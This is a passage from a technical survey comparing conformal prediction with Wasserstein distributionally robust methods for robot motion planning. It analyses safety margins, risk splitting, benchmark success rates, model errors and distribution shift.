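| Images: robust, 0.03 added | 96.5% | 63.1 of 1,000 | 6% |
| Questions: conformal, exact | 89.1% | 1.84 of 4 | 0% |
| Questions: robust, 0.002 added | 88.7% | 1.97 of 4 | 1.9% |
| Questions: robust, 0.003 added | 95.5% | 2.38 of 4 | 16% |

Increasing the added distance by 0.01 raised the average image set from 2.3 categories to 63.1, because 6% of calibrations produced a set with all 1,000 categories. The average in the remaining calibrations was 3.0. On the exam questions, the scores were so close to 1 that adding 0.003 pushed the threshold above 1 in 16% of calibrations. Lowering such a threshold to exactly 1 doesn't help, since every category still qualifies.

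When the score is a distance in metres, there is no such abrupt change, and a radius that is slightly too large makes the region only slightly larger. The choice of score therefore matters more for the robust method than for the conformal one.

### What a single score leaves out

This comparison favors the conformal method because a single number describes each encounter and the designer wants one quantile of it. An ambiguity set can describe the pedestrian's whole position, or her position and velocity, and a planner can use that detail.

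Suppose the errors are Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 50 cm along the pedestrian's direction of travel and 10 cm to the side. A disc that contains 90% of her positions has a radius of about 83 cm. For a robot that only needs to pass on her left, an extra 13 cm keeps the risk from her sideways movement at 10%. A distribution over positions includes this difference between directions, but a score based only on distance loses it. A designer using conformal prediction can recover much of it by choosing an ellipse instead of a disc before calibration.

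Keeping more of the state also takes more data. For the average-distance balls that most planners use, Liu and colleagues cite a classical result that the expected distance between a log of K outcomes and the true distribution shrinks as K^(−1/d) when each outcome consists of d ≥ 2 numbers. Halving this distance therefore takes sixteen times as much data when each outcome is a position and a velocity on the pavement (four numbers), compared with four times as much to halve the margin for a single score.

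## How conservatism grows between the uncertainty set and the plan

A region or ambiguity set of the right size can still lead to an overcautious plan. The planner has to turn the set into a rule about where the robot may go, apply the rule to every time step and obstacle, and check it quickly enough to act on the result. Each stage can add margin that more data often won't remove.

### Avoiding the whole region

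A conformal planner that avoids the whole prediction region counts harmless errors, where the pedestrian ends up farther from the robot than predicted, toward the accepted risk.

Suppose the robot passes on a pedestrian's left, and her sideways prediction errors are Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Only errors to the left are dangerous, and she ends up more than 1.28σ to the left of her predicted position 10% of the time. A margin of 1.28σ is therefore enough to keep the risk at 10%. A 90% interval leaves out 5% on each side, so a robot that avoids it keeps a margin of 1.64σ and runs a 5% risk, half the accepted level.

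A disc is more conservative. If the errors have standard deviation σ in every direction, a disc that contains 90% of them has a radius of 2.15σ. The table gives the margins, in standard deviations, for a robot that passes her in a straight line.

| Rule | Margin at δ = 0.1 | Actual risk | Margin at δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors towards the robot only | 1.28 | 10% | 2.33 |
| Interval on both sides | 1.64 | 5% | 2.58 |
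| CVaR of how far she crosses the robot's line | 1.75 | 4% | 2.67 |
| Disc | 2.15 | 1.6% | 3.03 |
| Any distribution with this mean and spread | 3.00 | 0.1% | 9.95 |

A designer who knows that the robot will always pass on the left can use the leftward error as the score and get the smallest margin. This doesn't work if the planner chooses a side after seeing the scene, because it might choose the left mainly when pedestrians drift left. With a separate 10% threshold for each side, the total risk could then reach 20%. Calibrating each side at 5% keeps the total risk within 10% whichever path the planner takes, but it brings the margin back to 1.64σ.

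A planner with a Wasserstein ball computes the probability that the person crosses the robot's line, so it ignores harmless errors, but it must add margin for the ambiguity radius. If σ is 30 cm and the ball is centred on the true distribution, the planner's margin equals the interval's when the ambiguity radius is 3 mm and the disc's when it is 1.3 cm.

Certifying such a small radius requires a large log of recorded errors. If the errors can reach 2 metres in any direction, the term in the formula from *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* that allows for a log being unrepresentative by chance falls to 1.3 cm only after about 130,000 recorded errors, at 95% confidence. The formula then adds a second term to this one.

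### Sharing the risk among steps and obstacles

Vu and Nguyen describe a method for covering a whole planning horizon that splits the risk equally over the time steps. A 5% risk split over 20 steps leaves 0.25% for each step. A finite region then requires at least 399 calibration trajectories, whereas scoring each trajectory by its largest weighted error requires only 19.

The margin wasted by splitting the risk depends on how closely the errors at different steps are related. Suppose the error at each step is Gaussian, with a two-sided limit. If the errors are independent, each step needs a limit of about 3.02σ, and splitting the risk adds almost no unnecessary margin. At the other extreme, a pedestrian who walks faster than predicted may be ahead of her predicted position by the same number of standard deviations at every step. A limit of 1.96σ then covers all 20 steps, but splitting still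 gives 3.02σ. Real walks fall between these extremes. With a trajectory-wide score, the calibrated threshold reflects the dependence in the data, so the designer doesn't have to estimate it.

Rahaman and colleagues extend this score to every planning time, look-ahead time and pedestrian. They divide each error by a normalising constant, such as its typical size, instead of multiplying it by a weight. A 30-second run with 60 planning times, 10 look-ahead times and four pedestrians involves 2,400 errors. Splitting a 5% risk among them would require at least 47,999 trajectories, while the single score still needs only 19.

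Badly chosen constants enlarge the regions, but they don't invalidate the guarantee. If one pedestrian's constant is half what it should be, her errors will determine most of the scores, and the other pedestrians' regions may nearly double. Poor predictions five seconds ahead can also enlarge the regions half a second ahead, although the safety proof for a robot that replans uses only the regions one step ahead.

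The margin also grows with the number of pedestrians. If ten pedestrians have independent errors, regions that contain all ten with 95% probability must extend 2.80σ, compared with 1.96σ for one pedestrian. The robot may pass only one of the ten, but the regions have to be valid for every path it could take.

Splitting the risk makes planners that use only the mean and covariance especially conservative. If ten obstacles share a 5% risk equally, the margin for each grows from 4.36 to 14.1 standard deviations, compared with 1.64 to 2.58 under a Gaussian assumption. Ekenberg and colleagues reduce this added conservatism by giving distant obstacles less of the risk. *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* avoids it by treating all obstacles as one unsafe set. Its algorithm moves each sample to the nearest unsafe point, so modelling a wall as ten boxes instead of one doesn't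 change the result.

### The shape of the region

A round region is larger than necessary when errors are larger in one direction than another. For the earlier pedestrian, whose errors had standard deviations of 50 cm along her path and 10 cm to the side, the 90% disc had a radius of 83 cm. An ellipse with the same coverage reaches 107 cm ahead of and behind her but only 21 cm to each side, and has about a third of the disc's area.

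*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calibrates ellipses of this kind. The tracking software estimates a covariance for the target's position, which defines an ellipse at each moment. This covariance may be wrong, because the measurements are nonlinear and the noise isn't Gaussian. The score is therefore the largest number of standard deviations by which the target strays beyond its ellipse during a mission. Enlarging the ellipses by the calibrated margin keeps the target inside at every scored moment with the stated probability. Calibration corrects the ellipses' size but not their proportions, so they still take up unnecessary space if the covariance overstates the uncertainty in some directions relative to others.

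Neither a disc nor an ellipse works well when the pedestrian might do one of two very different things. Suppose she waits at the kerb 80% of the time and crosses 20% of the time, and always ends up within 30 cm of one of two points 3 metres apart. If the predictor always predicts that she will wait, a 90% disc centred on the prediction must include some crossings, so its radius is at least 2.7 metres. It covers about 40 times the area where she might be, including pavement behind her where she never goes.

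A predictor that outputs both positions avoids this problem. The score can then be the distance to the nearer of the two, and the region becomes two discs with a radius of about 30 cm. The ranking argument for coverage still applies. A Wasserstein ball around the log also keeps the two groups separate, so the planner can consider a path between them. A set based on the mean and covariance does not keep them separate. The standard deviation along the line between the two positions is 1.2 metres, which gives a margin of 3.6 metres at δ = 0.1.

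Using the same region size everywhere adds further conservatism. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) points out that the standard conformal threshold does not depend on the current situation, although the accuracy of a robot's model may vary with the robot's state and action. The region is then larger than necessary wherever predictions are good.

*Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) divides the possible situations into cells and calibrates each cell separately, which leaves less data for each one. Its guarantee also applies to each time step separately. Keeping the total risk of a 20-step trip below 5% by dividing it evenly would allow 0.25% per step, and every cell would need at least 399 calibration cases.

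### Why high dimensions enlarge a Wasserstein ball

The distance between the log and the true distribution shrinks slowly in high dimensions because the same number of samples leaves larger gaps. Spacing samples 10 cm apart takes 10 along a one-metre line, 100 in a square with one-metre sides, 10,000 in a four-dimensional cube and 100 million in an eight-dimensional cube. Turning the true distribution into the log means moving the probability mass in these gaps to the nearest samples, so the average gap sets a lower limit on a certified radius.

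Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, prove a similar limit for reachable sets. A reachable set contains every state that a system could be in after a time T. In the worst case, recovering it to within a distance r from independent samples takes a number of samples that grows like

(e^(LT)/r)ⁿ

Here n is the number of state variables, and L limits how quickly nearby trajectories can separate. With four variables, halving r takes 16 times as many samples, and so does extending T long enough for errors to double. No estimator based on independent samples can avoid this growth. A conformal region is easier to calibrate because it only has to contain most of the probability, so it can miss distant states that the system seldom reaches.

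Learning the uncertainty set only in the dimensions that the constraints use can avoid much of this conservatism. Obstacles restrict a robot's position, so *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* learns a Wasserstein ball for the robot's two-dimensional position. This ball is much smaller than the projection of a ball learned for the full state.

The paper tests the idea on a simulated drone that has eight state variables and must avoid obstacles and stay within a limit on control effort. The planner learns one sequence of balls for position and another for control effort, then adds the two worst-case probabilities of violating a constraint. It found a plan in every run across three environments, taking 4 to 10 seconds on average. A conformal score reduces each outcome further, to one number, so the amount of data needed to calibrate it doesn't depend on the dimension of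 the state.

### How ambiguity grows along a trip

A robot's motion can also enlarge the ambiguity set. If one time step can multiply the distance between two states by up to L, a Wasserstein ball of radius ε may need a radius of Lε after that step. Figueiredo and colleagues use this rule because it is quick to compute.

For their simulated tractor-trailer, the certified factor is 1.21 per step and a trip takes about 90 steps, so the bound grows by a factor of 1.21⁹⁰, or about 28 million. A radius of 1 mm would become 28 km, even without new noise. The bound grows much faster than the real uncertainty because the rule assumes the greatest possible stretching at every step.

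This explains why their planner never found a certified plan without relearning its balls along the way. But relearning takes a lot of data, since a new ball at step 50 requires 50 fresh noise samples for every simulated trajectory. The new balls also share the total allowed error probability β, so each needs higher confidence and therefore a larger radius.

*Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* keeps the growth under control for linear robots with stable feedback:

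1. It separates the robot's state into a planned position and a random error. The error doesn't depend on which path the robot follows, so the planner can learn its distribution once and reuse it for every path.
2. It learns Wasserstein balls from data at selected time steps. The benchmark uses 20 of them, the last at step 39.
3. For every other step, it reuses the centre of one of these balls and enlarges the radius by a bound on how much the error distribution has changed in between.

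The third step works because feedback shrinks the effect of old disturbances. If the controller halves the error at each step, the effect of a disturbance shrinks by a factor of about 1,000 in ten steps. The error distribution therefore changes little late in the trip, and a ball learned then needs little enlargement for the steps that follow. Only the 20 learned balls share the allowance β, so the confidence is the same for a trip of any length.

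Feedback can't do this for a pedestrian, because the robot doesn't control her. A conformal planner instead measures its prediction errors separately at each look-ahead time, so its regions grow only as fast as those errors, without a worst-case stretching factor.

### CVaR and faster calculations

Replacing a chance constraint with CVaR raises the margin in the first table from 1.28σ to 1.75σ, or by 14 cm if σ is 30 cm. The difference shrinks to about 2 cm once the planner also allows for ambiguity. With an ambiguity radius of 1.3 cm and δ = 0.1, the worst-case CVaR constraint requires a margin of 66 cm, and the exact worst-case chance constraint requires 64 cm. At that distance the pedestrian seldom crosses the robot's line, so it matters little that CVaR also depends on how far she crosses it.

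The risk map in *Distributionally robust risk map for learning-based motion planning and control* defines its loss for one obstacle at one prediction time. Limiting the risk of a whole trip would therefore require a further step, such as dividing the allowed risk among obstacles and prediction times.

Approximations that speed up planning can add more conservatism than CVaR itself. Zolanvari and Cherukuri replace the recorded samples with a few cluster centres, then enlarge the radius by the largest distance between any sample and its centre. The average distance would be enough, because the 1-Wasserstein distance measures how far mass moves on average.

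The simulation uses a radius of 0.001 and five clusters, for an obstacle that moves by up to 0.45 along each axis. A single sample 0.1 away from its cluster's centre would make the radius about 100 times larger. At the simulation's 5% risk level, each unit of radius can add up to 20 units of clearance, although the obstacle's range of movement caps the total.

Their other approximation requires the robot to be safely beyond one particular side of the obstacle. For a square obstacle, this turns the forbidden area into a larger rectangle with sharp corners. A robot that rounds a corner diagonally must stay up to 41% further from it than from a flat side. In their simulation, the robot could explore more freely when the planner used the full set of samples without either approximation.

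### Passing through narrow gaps

*Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* tests how much these losses matter on a simulated robot with a four-dimensional linear model. The scattered environment has few obstacles, the cluttered one has many, and the random one has ten obstacles of random size and position. The other environments each contain a passage between 0.18 and 1.5 units wide. Each planner had 100 runs per environment and 300 seconds per run.

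Two of the planners, Summers's from 2018 and the one by Ekenberg and colleagues, use only the mean and covariance of the noise. The other four planners share the same certified Wasserstein balls and differ only in how they check a position:

- The exact check computes the worst-case collision probability by moving the nearest samples first.
- The region check draws a circle that contains enough probability under every distribution in the set, and requires the whole circle to be free of obstacles.
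- The hybrid check tries the region check first and runs the exact check if it fails.
- The selective check does the same, but it learns where the exact check is likely to succeed and often skips it elsewhere.

The table shows the percentage of runs in which each planner found a path.

| Noise and environment | Summers | Ekenberg and colleagues | Exact | Region | Hybrid | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
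| Gaussian, random | 13 | 25 | 34 | 75 | 73 | 81 |
| Gaussian, scattered | 100 | 100 | 52 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gaussian, cluttered | 100 | 97 | 45 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gaussian, passage 1.5 | 100 | 100 | 85 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gaussian, passage 1.0 | 100 | 100 | 89 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gaussian, passage 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 86 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gaussian, passage 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 82 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
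| Gaussian, passage 0.18 | 0 | 0 | 81 | 0 | 86 | 97 |
| Non-Gaussian, random | 3 | 9 | 27 | 60 | 66 | 76 |
| Non-Gaussian, scattered | 100 | 100 | 41 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Non-Gaussian, cluttered | 100 | 95 | 34 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Non-Gaussian, passage 1.5 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Non-Gaussian, passage 1.0 | 100 | 100 | 87 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Non-Gaussian, passage 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 73 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
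| Non-Gaussian, passage 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 71 | 0 | 33 | 33 |

The moment-based planners did well where there was plenty of room, and Summers's planner took about 0.01 seconds in the scattered and cluttered environments. With Gaussian noise, neither found a path through the passage of width 0.3, whereas the selective planner always did. With non-Gaussian noise, both failed even at a width of 0.5. In simulations of the paths that the planners found, 99% to 100% of trials succeeded. The narrow passages were therefore safe, and the moment-based planners failed there because they were too conservative.

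The region and exact checks use the same ambiguity sets, so comparing them isolates the effect of avoiding a whole region. The region check never found a path through the narrowest passage for either kind of noise, while the exact check did in 81% and 71% of runs. But the exact check was much slower, averaging 155 seconds per successful run in the 0.3 passage with Gaussian noise, compared with 0.28 seconds for the region check. It also ran out of time in about half of the scattered runs, where the region check always succeeded.

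The hybrid check's success rate in the last row is 33%, also because of the time limit: in the failed runs, the search hadn't found a complete path after 300 seconds. A larger safety margin can't explain why the hybrid check did worse than the exact check, which succeeded in 71% of runs, because the hybrid check accepts every position that the exact check accepts.

The paper defines its safety threshold as the minimum probability of avoiding the obstacles at each step, then sets it to 0.01. Taken literally, that would allow a collision probability of up to 99%. The 0.01 is presumably the accepted collision probability, which fits the paper's description of its thresholds as strict. The drone experiment has the same problem, with a printed threshold of 0.02.

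The Wasserstein planners also had an unusually large sample of 100 million trajectories. At a 1% risk level, the 1% of the probability mass nearest an obstacle must lie, on average, at least 100 times the Wasserstein radius away from it. With the benchmark's confidence settings, the part of the radius that allows for an unlucky sample requires a distance of about 2% of the full range of the error. With 1,000 trajectories, it would require about seven times the full range. The robot would have to stay much further from an obstacle than any disturbance could push it, so a planner that assumed the worst possible disturbance would be less conservative.

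The benchmark therefore shows what Wasserstein sets can achieve with almost unlimited data, but not that they would outperform moment sets with a short log. The comparison also favours the moment-based planners in one respect, because their method assumes the designer knows the mean and covariance.

### Comparing the two kinds of planner directly

No published study appears to run a conformal planner and a distributionally robust planner on the same task. Long and colleagues recommend conformal prediction as the default when calibration and deployment conditions match, but they compare thresholds for a single score, not the paths a robot would take.

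One reason is that the two kinds of certified planners solve different problems. *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* and Figueiredo and colleagues treat the robot's own motion as uncertain and the obstacles as stationary. Lindemann and colleagues assume the robot moves exactly as planned among pedestrians whose motion is uncertain.

The closest available comparison is by Figueiredo and colleagues, who tested their planner against ε-RandUP-RRT. That method simulates 1,000 possible trajectories and draws the smallest convex shape around the positions at each time step. It then enlarges each shape slightly and requires the whole shape to avoid the obstacles. Conformal planners also keep a whole region clear of obstacles, but ε-RandUP-RRT does not calibrate its region, which is meant to contain every possible state rather than a chosen share of the probability.

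| Simulated system | Runs solved with Wasserstein balls | Runs solved with convex regions |
|---|---|---|
| Car in a maze | 100% | 85% |
| Unicycle in a maze | 100% | 80% |
| Double integrator | 100% | 100% |
| System that switches between five modes | 100% | 0% |
| Tractor-trailer | 100% | 0% |

The convex regions may have failed on the switching system because a convex shape includes the empty space between separate groups of trajectories. On the tractor-trailer, the planner with convex regions reached its two-minute limit in all 20 runs, so that result may reflect computing time more than conservatism.

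A direct comparison would be easiest with planners that use tuned radii, because several of them already handle moving obstacles. The two planners being compared could use the same predictor, log and robot. A fair comparison would require tuning the radius on separate data and holding both planners to the same risk level for the whole trip.

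## When the planner's model is wrong

In the narrow-passage benchmark, the simulated robot moved exactly as its planner's equations predicted, apart from random noise. In practice, tyres slip, motors weaken and predictions of how fast people walk can be wrong. Even if the recorded data still represent the conditions the robot will meet, some modelling errors require extra margin and others invalidate the guarantee.

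### A predictor that is always a metre off

Suppose a software fault places every prediction one metre too far along the pedestrian's path. Before the fault, the errors were Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.42 metres in every direction, which gives the earlier 90% disc its radius of 0.9 metres. If the robot kept using this disc, the disc would contain the pedestrian only about 32% of the time.

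The designer can restore the guarantee by running the faulty predictor on the 99 recorded encounters and calibrating again. The 90th smallest score rises to about 1.6 metres, and the new disc contains the pedestrian 90% of the time, because the ranking argument doesn't depend on the predictor's accuracy. But the disc has three times the area, and much of that area is in the wrong place, because the disc reaches 2.6 metres ahead of the pedestrian's average position and only 0.6 metres behind.

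The extra radius a Wasserstein ball needs to cover a predictor's bias depends on where the ball is centred. If the log records the direction and distance of each error, a ball centred on those errors shifts with the bias and needs no extra radius. A ball centred on the predictor's own forecast needs another metre of radius to cover a one-metre bias, even if the forecast is otherwise perfect. At δ = 0.1, the ε/δ rule turns that metre into 10 metres of extra clearance.

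A designer using conformal prediction can also remove the bias by estimating the average error on separate data and subtracting it from every prediction, which returns the radius to about 0.9 metres. Calibration guarantees coverage even if nobody notices the bias, but correcting the bias saves most of the space.

### Recording the robot as it will drive

The same approach works for errors in the model of the robot itself, provided the data are collected with the robot driven as the planner will drive it. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026), which plans with a learned model of the robot's encoded observations, states this condition as a requirement that prediction errors while the controller is running be exchangeable with those in the calibration set.

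This condition is harder to satisfy when predicting the robot's own motion than when predicting a pedestrian who ignores the robot, because the planner chooses the robot's actions. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* gives the example of tyre slip on ice, which can vary with speed. Data from slow runs is of little use for predicting slip at higher speeds.

*Pixels to Proofs* also keeps the robot near familiar states. It fits an ellipsoid that contains most of the calibration states and requires the planner's predicted states to stay inside. This doesn't guarantee exchangeability, because the robot may visit familiar states in different proportions than the calibration data. Suppose sharp turns make up 5% of the calibration data, and a 90% region misses all of them along with about 5% of the other movements. If half of the robot's movements are sharp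 turns, the miss rate rises from 10% to about 53%.

### Calibrating over whole planning problems

*Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* accounts for the planner's choice of actions by calibrating on whole planning problems, each with a start, a goal, obstacles and a time limit. The designer needs an approximate model with the same states and controls as the real robot, and must be able to run the robot during calibration. The calibration problems and the new problem must be drawn independently from the same distribution.

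The method has four steps:

1. For each calibration problem, find control sequences that reach the goal safely according to the model.
2. Run them on the real robot. The score is the largest distance between the modelled and actual states, over all these sequences and all time steps.
3. Compute the conformal threshold from the scores.
4. In a new problem, enlarge the obstacles and shrink the goal by this threshold, then plan with the model as though it were exact.

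The score has to cover every control sequence that solves the original problem in the model, because the designer can't know which one the planner will choose. Any plan that solves the tightened problem also solves the original one in the model, so the score already covers it.

Running every possible sequence is infeasible, so the experiments use ten per problem. A new plan generated in the same way would still have the stated coverage, because its error has the same distribution as each of the ten errors, and none of those exceeds the largest. But the planner searches the tightened problem, where its plans may take longer detours and build up larger errors, so the guarantee is only approximate in practice.

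The first test simulates a car that moves forward at a constant speed and can only steer. The real car is 5% to 20% slower than the model. Each problem has five circular obstacles in a 25-by-25-unit square, and a circular goal with a radius of 5 units. Since the steering is correct, a car that is 20% slower is always 80% as far from its start as planned. If it aims for a point 25 units away, it stops 5 units short, and a threshold of 5 would shrink the goal to a single point.

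With 100 calibration problems for each slowdown, coverage exceeded the target every time. A larger slowdown increased the threshold, so the planner solved fewer problems. As with the biased predictor, much of this margin is unnecessary because the car only lags towards its start, but the threshold adds room in every direction. Measuring the slowdown and correcting the model would remove most of this margin.

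The second test uses a simulated quadrotor with six state variables and random disturbances. The planner's model is a neural network. At a 90% target, all the plans the method returned reached the goal safely. At a 30% target, about 80% did. Planning with the network alone succeeded in about 55% of the same problems.

These rates exclude problems for which the planner found no plan. The theorem limits how often the model error exceeds the threshold across all new problems, so the failure rate among returned plans can be higher than that limit. If the error exceeds the threshold in 10% of problems and the planner finds a plan in only half of all problems, up to 20% of the returned plans could fail. This did not appear in the tests, where returned plans succeeded more often than the target required.

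*Safety Beyond the Training Data* (2026) instead calibrates the model's errors at individual states and actions, and its controller accounts for how those errors build up along a trajectory. The method performed robustly on variants of a simulated car with four state variables and a quadcopter with twelve, even where the learned model was poor. Its guarantee covers a single task, unlike that of constraint tightening, which extends to new problems from the same distribution.

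### What an ambiguity tube assumes

A distributionally robust planner doesn't require a known noise distribution, but it often relies on strong assumptions about how noise affects the robot. *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* assumes that the disturbances are independent, identically distributed and within a known range, and that the dynamics are known and either linear or feedback-linearizable. Its Wasserstein balls, one for each time step, form an ambiguity tube.

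**Known dynamics.** If the dynamics are wrong, the robot's error depends on its path, so one tube no longer fits every path. Suppose the robot reaches only 90% of its planned speed, and feedback halves its position error every second. At a planned speed of v metres per second, it loses another 0.1v metres each second, so its lag e settles where

e = 0.5e + 0.1v

or e = 0.2v. The robot lags by 10 cm at half a metre per second and by 20 cm at one metre per second. A tube learned at the lower speed is therefore centred 10 cm away from where it should be at the higher speed.

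A larger radius can absorb this error. By the triangle inequality,

W(truth, centre) ≤ W(truth, model) + W(model, centre)

so the designer can add a bound on the model error to the radius that covers the limited data. Adding 10 cm makes the ball valid again, but at δ = 0.01 it also adds 10 metres to the clearance that the worst 1% of cases must have on average. If the designer knows that *no* position is off by more than 10 cm, it is much cheaper to enlarge every obstacle by 10 cm. The ball is so expensive because it allows all of the error to fall on the few cases closest to a collision.

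A gust of wind that lasts several seconds violates the assumption of independent noise, because it makes successive disturbances depend on each other. The balls learned directly from recorded trajectories remain valid, because each sample comes from a separate run and includes the whole gust. The other balls rely on a bound on how much the error distribution can change between time steps, which may fail if the noise distribution changes, for example because the wind strengthens after the last recorded step.

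The radius includes a term proportional to the width of the error range, which is assumed to be known. If the true range is twice as wide as assumed, the exponent in the underlying probability bound falls to a quarter of its value. A stated 5% chance that this term is too small then becomes 0.05^(1/4), or about 47%. The planner would still return plans, with no warning that their guarantee was much weaker than stated.

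### Nonlinear dynamics with unknown noise

Figueiredo and colleagues' planner allows nonlinear dynamics and noise of unknown range, but it still needs a correct model, independent noise samples and a bound on how much one step can stretch the distance between two states.

A looser stretching bound makes the planner more conservative. For the neural network that represents the tractor-trailer, two bounds are valid: the factor of 1.21 per step given earlier and a looser factor of 1.65. Figueiredo and colleagues estimated the true value at 1.10. Each plan used about ten learned balls, so each ball had to cover roughly nine of the trip's 90 steps. Over nine steps, a factor of 1.21 multiplies a ball's radius by about 6, and a factor of 1.65 multiplies it by about 90. With the looser bound, the planner's success rate fell from 100% to 5%.

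An error in the model itself is more serious. A designer can estimate noise from driving data by subtracting the model's prediction from the observed next state, but the resulting samples also include any model error. If that error depends on speed or steering, the samples no longer come from a single noise distribution, which violates the theorem's assumption.

Relearning the balls doesn't correct the model either, because the planner simulates each new batch of trajectories with the same model. By the tenth stage, it has simulated 605,000 tractor-trailer trajectories, far more than anyone could drive. With a stretching factor of 1.21, a model error of up to 1 mm per step would require increasing the radius by about 2 cm after nine steps and by more than 100 km after 90. This worst case is very pessimistic, but more simulation wouldn't reduce it.

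The benchmarks don't test this kind of error. The tractor-trailer's neural network approximates a standard model of such vehicles, but Figueiredo and colleagues treat the network as the true vehicle when planning and when checking the plans. The noise is also very small, with a standard deviation of 0.0001 units per step for a vehicle avoiding an obstacle one unit wide. Even without stretching, a constant model error of the same size would add up to about nine times the noise over 90 steps, because random errors partly cancel. The perfect safety record is therefore evidence that the planner handles noise correctly, but not that it would keep a real tractor-trailer safe.

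### Using feedback to certify the radius

A robot has only one state at each moment, so it can't collect many samples from its current state distribution. *L1-DRAC* (Gahlawat, Karumanchi and Hovakimyan, 2025) avoids the need for samples with a controller that keeps the robot's distribution within a known Wasserstein distance of the model's distribution. L1 adaptive control, the method it builds on, has flown on a Learjet and on NASA's AirSTAR, a scaled-down transport aircraft.

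The controller runs a predictor alongside the robot. At short intervals, it compares the predicted state with the measured one and uses the difference to estimate the model's error. It filters out rapid changes in the estimate and adjusts its command to cancel the rest. If the filter responds quickly enough and measurements are frequent enough, the true distribution always stays within a radius ρ of the model's. This guarantee holds with certainty, so it needs no allowance β for the chance that the logged data are unrepresentative.

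*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Adaptive Covariance Steering* uses this radius in a covariance-steering planner based on the 2-Wasserstein distance. This distance averages squared distances, so moving a fraction δ of the mass by ρ/√δ uses the whole radius ρ. The extra margin is therefore ρ/√δ instead of ε/δ. For a radius of 10 cm and a risk level of 1%, the margin is 1 metre instead of 10 metres. If the safe region has several sides, the planner divides δ among them, which increases the margin for each side.

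The method replaces data with assumptions about the missing part of the model:

- The known part of the dynamics is linear, and feedback makes it stable.
- The designer knows limits on how quickly the missing part changes and how large it can become.
- The missing part acts through the same channels as the controls, so the robot can oppose it directly.

For example, the last condition excludes a crosswind that pushes a wheeled robot sideways, because the robot's wheels can't push back in that direction. The radius also includes a constant that depends on the strength of the known noise, so it stays above zero even if the model is perfect.

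The paper on covariance steering proves its safety result but reports no experiments. *Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control* extends the approach to moving obstacles that don't react to the robot. It adds the controller's radius to a radius learned from samples of the obstacles' positions, and reports simulations with both kinds of uncertainty. Its constraint applies only when the planner updates, so protecting the robot between updates would require a larger radius.

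### Which errors cost margin and which void the guarantee

The table compares a conformal region calibrated on real runs with an ambiguity tube that relies on a model of the robot.

| What is wrong | Conformal region | Ambiguity tube |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown noise distribution | Guarantee holds | Guarantee holds |
| Robot departs from its equations | Larger region | Guarantee fails unless the radius includes a bound on the error |
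| Disturbances persist across steps | Guarantee holds if each score covers a whole run | Guarantee can fail |
| Disturbances exceed the assumed range | No range to assume | Confidence falls, unless the method learns the range from data |
| Planner drives in ways the log doesn't cover | Guarantee fails | Guarantee holds if the model is correct |

The conformal column applies only to errors that the score measures. In the CARLA street crossing, for example, Lindemann and colleagues' regions covered errors in predicting the pedestrians, but not the mismatch between the planner's simplified car model and the simulated car. Covering both would require adding a calibrated margin for the car and dividing the accepted risk between the two margins.

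The best argument for relying on a model, shown in the last row of the table, is that a correct model applies to manoeuvres the robot has never performed, whereas a conformal region needs recordings that represent them. For a delivery robot that repeats similar trips, a hundred test runs are probably easier to obtain than a trustworthy bound on the model's error. But the designer may have to find such a bound for an emergency manoeuvre that is too dangerous to rehearse.

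## When deployment differs from calibration

A delivery robot calibrated in summer may still be operating in an icy January, when pedestrians behave differently for reasons unrelated to the robot. In that case, neither the ranking argument for conformal regions nor the certified radius of an ambiguity set applies.

Distributionally robust methods handle such changes well only if the designer makes the ambiguity set larger than sampling error requires. Without that extra margin, their reputation for producing decisions that remain robust when the distribution shifts, which is also how Long and colleagues introduce them, is not justified.

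### A radius that shrinks with data

A certified radius covers only sampling error, so it shrinks as the log grows. The earlier pedestrian predictor had a 0.9-quantile of 1.6 metres and errors of at most 2 metres. Its certified radius was 43 cm with 1,000 scores and would be 4.3 cm with 100,000.

Suppose ice adds 20 cm to every error, so the robot needs a threshold of 1.8 metres. The small log gives about 2.03 metres, which is still enough. The large log gives 1.64 metres, and coverage falls to about 82%. The small log's apparent protection came from its margin for sampling error, and it disappeared when the designer collected more data.

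A designer who holds the radius constant as the log grows keeps some protection against distribution shift. The part of the radius not needed to cover sampling error then acts as a shift budget, an assumed upper limit on how far the deployment distribution lies from the calibration distribution. Iutzeler and Mazoyer's theorem uses extra radius in this way. But the log covers only the old conditions, so the designer has to set the budget from other knowledge, such as how people walk on ice.

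Conformal regions also need a shift budget. Every correction for shift that Long and colleagues study, whether conformal or robust, takes this budget as an input, and they stress that all of the corrections depend on assumptions.

### Budgets for moved errors and replaced cases

The simplest budget assumes that every error changes by at most η. More precisely, it must be possible to pair the calibration errors with the deployment errors so that no pair differs by more than η. If a calibration error is at most q, its partner is at most q + η. A threshold of q + η therefore covers at least as much of the deployment distribution as q covers of the calibration distribution. The two corrected thresholds are:

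- Conformal: the conformal threshold + η
- Robust: the log's quantile + the radius for sampling error + η

This kind of shift favours neither method, because both add the same distance.

Other shifts leave most errors alone and change a few completely. In fog, most people may walk as before while a few step off the kerb without seeing the robot. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, allow for both kinds of change. In their model, which takes its name from a distance between distributions, every error may move by up to η, and then a fraction ρ of the cases may move anywhere. They prove that the largest possible (1 − δ)-quantile after such a shift is

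q(1 − δ + ρ) + η

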